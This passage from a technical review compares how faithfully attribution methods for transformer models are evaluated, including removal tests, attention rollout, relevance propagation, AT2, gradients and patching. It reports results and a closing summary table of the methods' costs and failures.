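|---|---|---|---|---|
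| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Rollout is almost useless when judged by correlation, but the gap shows that its ranking holds some information. Leave-one-out scores did much worse than relevance propagation on long reviews, even though the test also works by removing tokens. Long reviews often repeat the same opinion in different words, so deleting one of those words changes little.

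Which method scores better can also depend on whether the most or least relevant parts are removed first. *Revisiting LRP* adds relevance for position encodings to AttnLRP and tests the new version on image classifiers. It beat AttnLRP by an average of 3.97 points over three model sizes when the least relevant parts were removed first, but did slightly worse in half the cases when the most relevant parts were removed first.

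### Unusual inputs

Removing words may leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output might change because the text is strange rather than because the model needed those words. Liu and colleagues responded by averaging the effects of deleting the token, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token. This makes the result less dependent on any one method, but all three can still produce unusual states.

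The problem is smaller when the removed part is a whole passage or sentence, since the remaining text usually still makes sense. How much it matters also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define an influential passage as one whose removal would substantially change the response, and a removal test measures that directly. The test is less suited to showing how the model used the passage in its original run.

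Other researchers have tried gentler forms of removal, which can introduce new errors. Huang and Chan examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how much of the original output is preserved. A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words, so it can do well without ranking the words any better. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the test kept 80 words on average with random scores and gave a result of 0.132. It kept 17 words with raw attention and gave 0.052, and it kept 8 with value zeroing and gave 0.032.

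Their correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $n$ words:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With this change, every method beat random scores on average at choosing which words to keep. Raw attention was still close to random at choosing which words to remove (0.768 against 0.779 in one model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the other). No method did best on both tests. The corrected test still blanks out word embeddings, so it reduces but doesn't eliminate the problem of unusual inputs.

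### Gradients as a standard

Some studies avoid removal tests by comparing an explanation with gradients, but the result depends on the type of gradient. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Huang and Chan compared them with plain gradients by removing high-scoring words. In one of their two models, integrated gradients did better on short film reviews (0.435 to 0.374) but worse on long ones (0.442 to 0.489).

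Mathematical guarantees don't settle which type to use. Integrated gradients always give the same result for networks that compute the same function, a guarantee AttnLRP lacks. But in You and colleagues' small image classifiers without a softmax, integrated gradients correlated negatively with leave-one-out scores (−0.37).

Gradients nearly matched blanking out on broad averages, such as influence by position, but not on the ranking of individual words in a particular text, so they are more dependable for the averages.

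### When removal is both method and judge

AT2 learns from random removals, and the LDS also tests it on random removals. Kang and colleagues used the same masking for training and testing, and AttriCoT measures the same log-probability as its test. These methods have an advantage over those that don't use removals.

The advantage that removal-based methods have on removal tests has limits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples, so it could not succeed by memorizing the effects of particular removals. The leave-one-out results on long reviews also show that a removal-based method can score worse than other methods on a removal test when the method and the test remove tokens differently.

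A stronger answer comes from a different kind of test, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used questions with several passages, only two of them relevant. They kept the passages AT2 scored highest and let the model answer again. This improved its answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by a separate linear model with 32 ablations. The test measures usefulness more than faithfulness, though, because a passage can help with a second answer even if it had little influence on the first.

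### The methods side by side

The costs in the table are in addition to an ordinary run of the model.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Weight on each token in one head or layer | Almost none | Predicts removal effects once AT2 weights the heads | Gives attention sinks high scores |
| Attention rollout | Product of attention maps over layers | Matrix products | Correlation of 0.71 with blank-out in a small encoder | Near-zero correlation in BERT; collapses onto the first token in deep decoders |
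| Attention flow | Maximum flow through the attention graph | Much slower than rollout | Correlation of 0.70 in the same encoder | Averaging heads can hide a decisive token |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Attention links that support a chosen output | One backward pass | Few sign errors in the tests by Liu and colleagues | Ignores opposition between heads |
| ALTI and DecompX | Each token's contribution to a vector | Extra calculation; DecompX needs much memory | ALTI-based routes found most of a known circuit in seconds | Hold attention weights fixed |
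| Relevance propagation | Share of the output score passed back to each token | One backward pass | Largest removal gaps in the tests by You and colleagues | AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication |
| AT2 | Predicted effect of removing a token | About 64,000 runs once, then under half a run per response | Matches methods that ablate every example | Doesn't show the route information took |
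| Removing one input at a time | A token's total effect | One run per token | AttriCoT's results on reasoning traces | Misses tokens that carry the same information |
| Value zeroing | Change in a layer's output without a token's content | About one run per token | Highest blank-out correlation in the BLiMP tests, at about 0.3 | Often near random in large decoders |
| Attention knockout | Change in the output when tokens can't attend to others | One run per set of blocked edges | 42% of edges nearly preserved a video model's accuracy | Shifts weight to other tokens; can miss relay tokens |
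| Ablation and activation patching | Effect of replacing an internal state | At least one run per component | Traced the indirect-object circuit | Backup heads hide effects; patched states can be unusual |
| Attribution patching | Estimated effect of patching | One backward pass | Attribution methods were among the best in the tests by Mueller and colleagues | Fails when attention is saturated |
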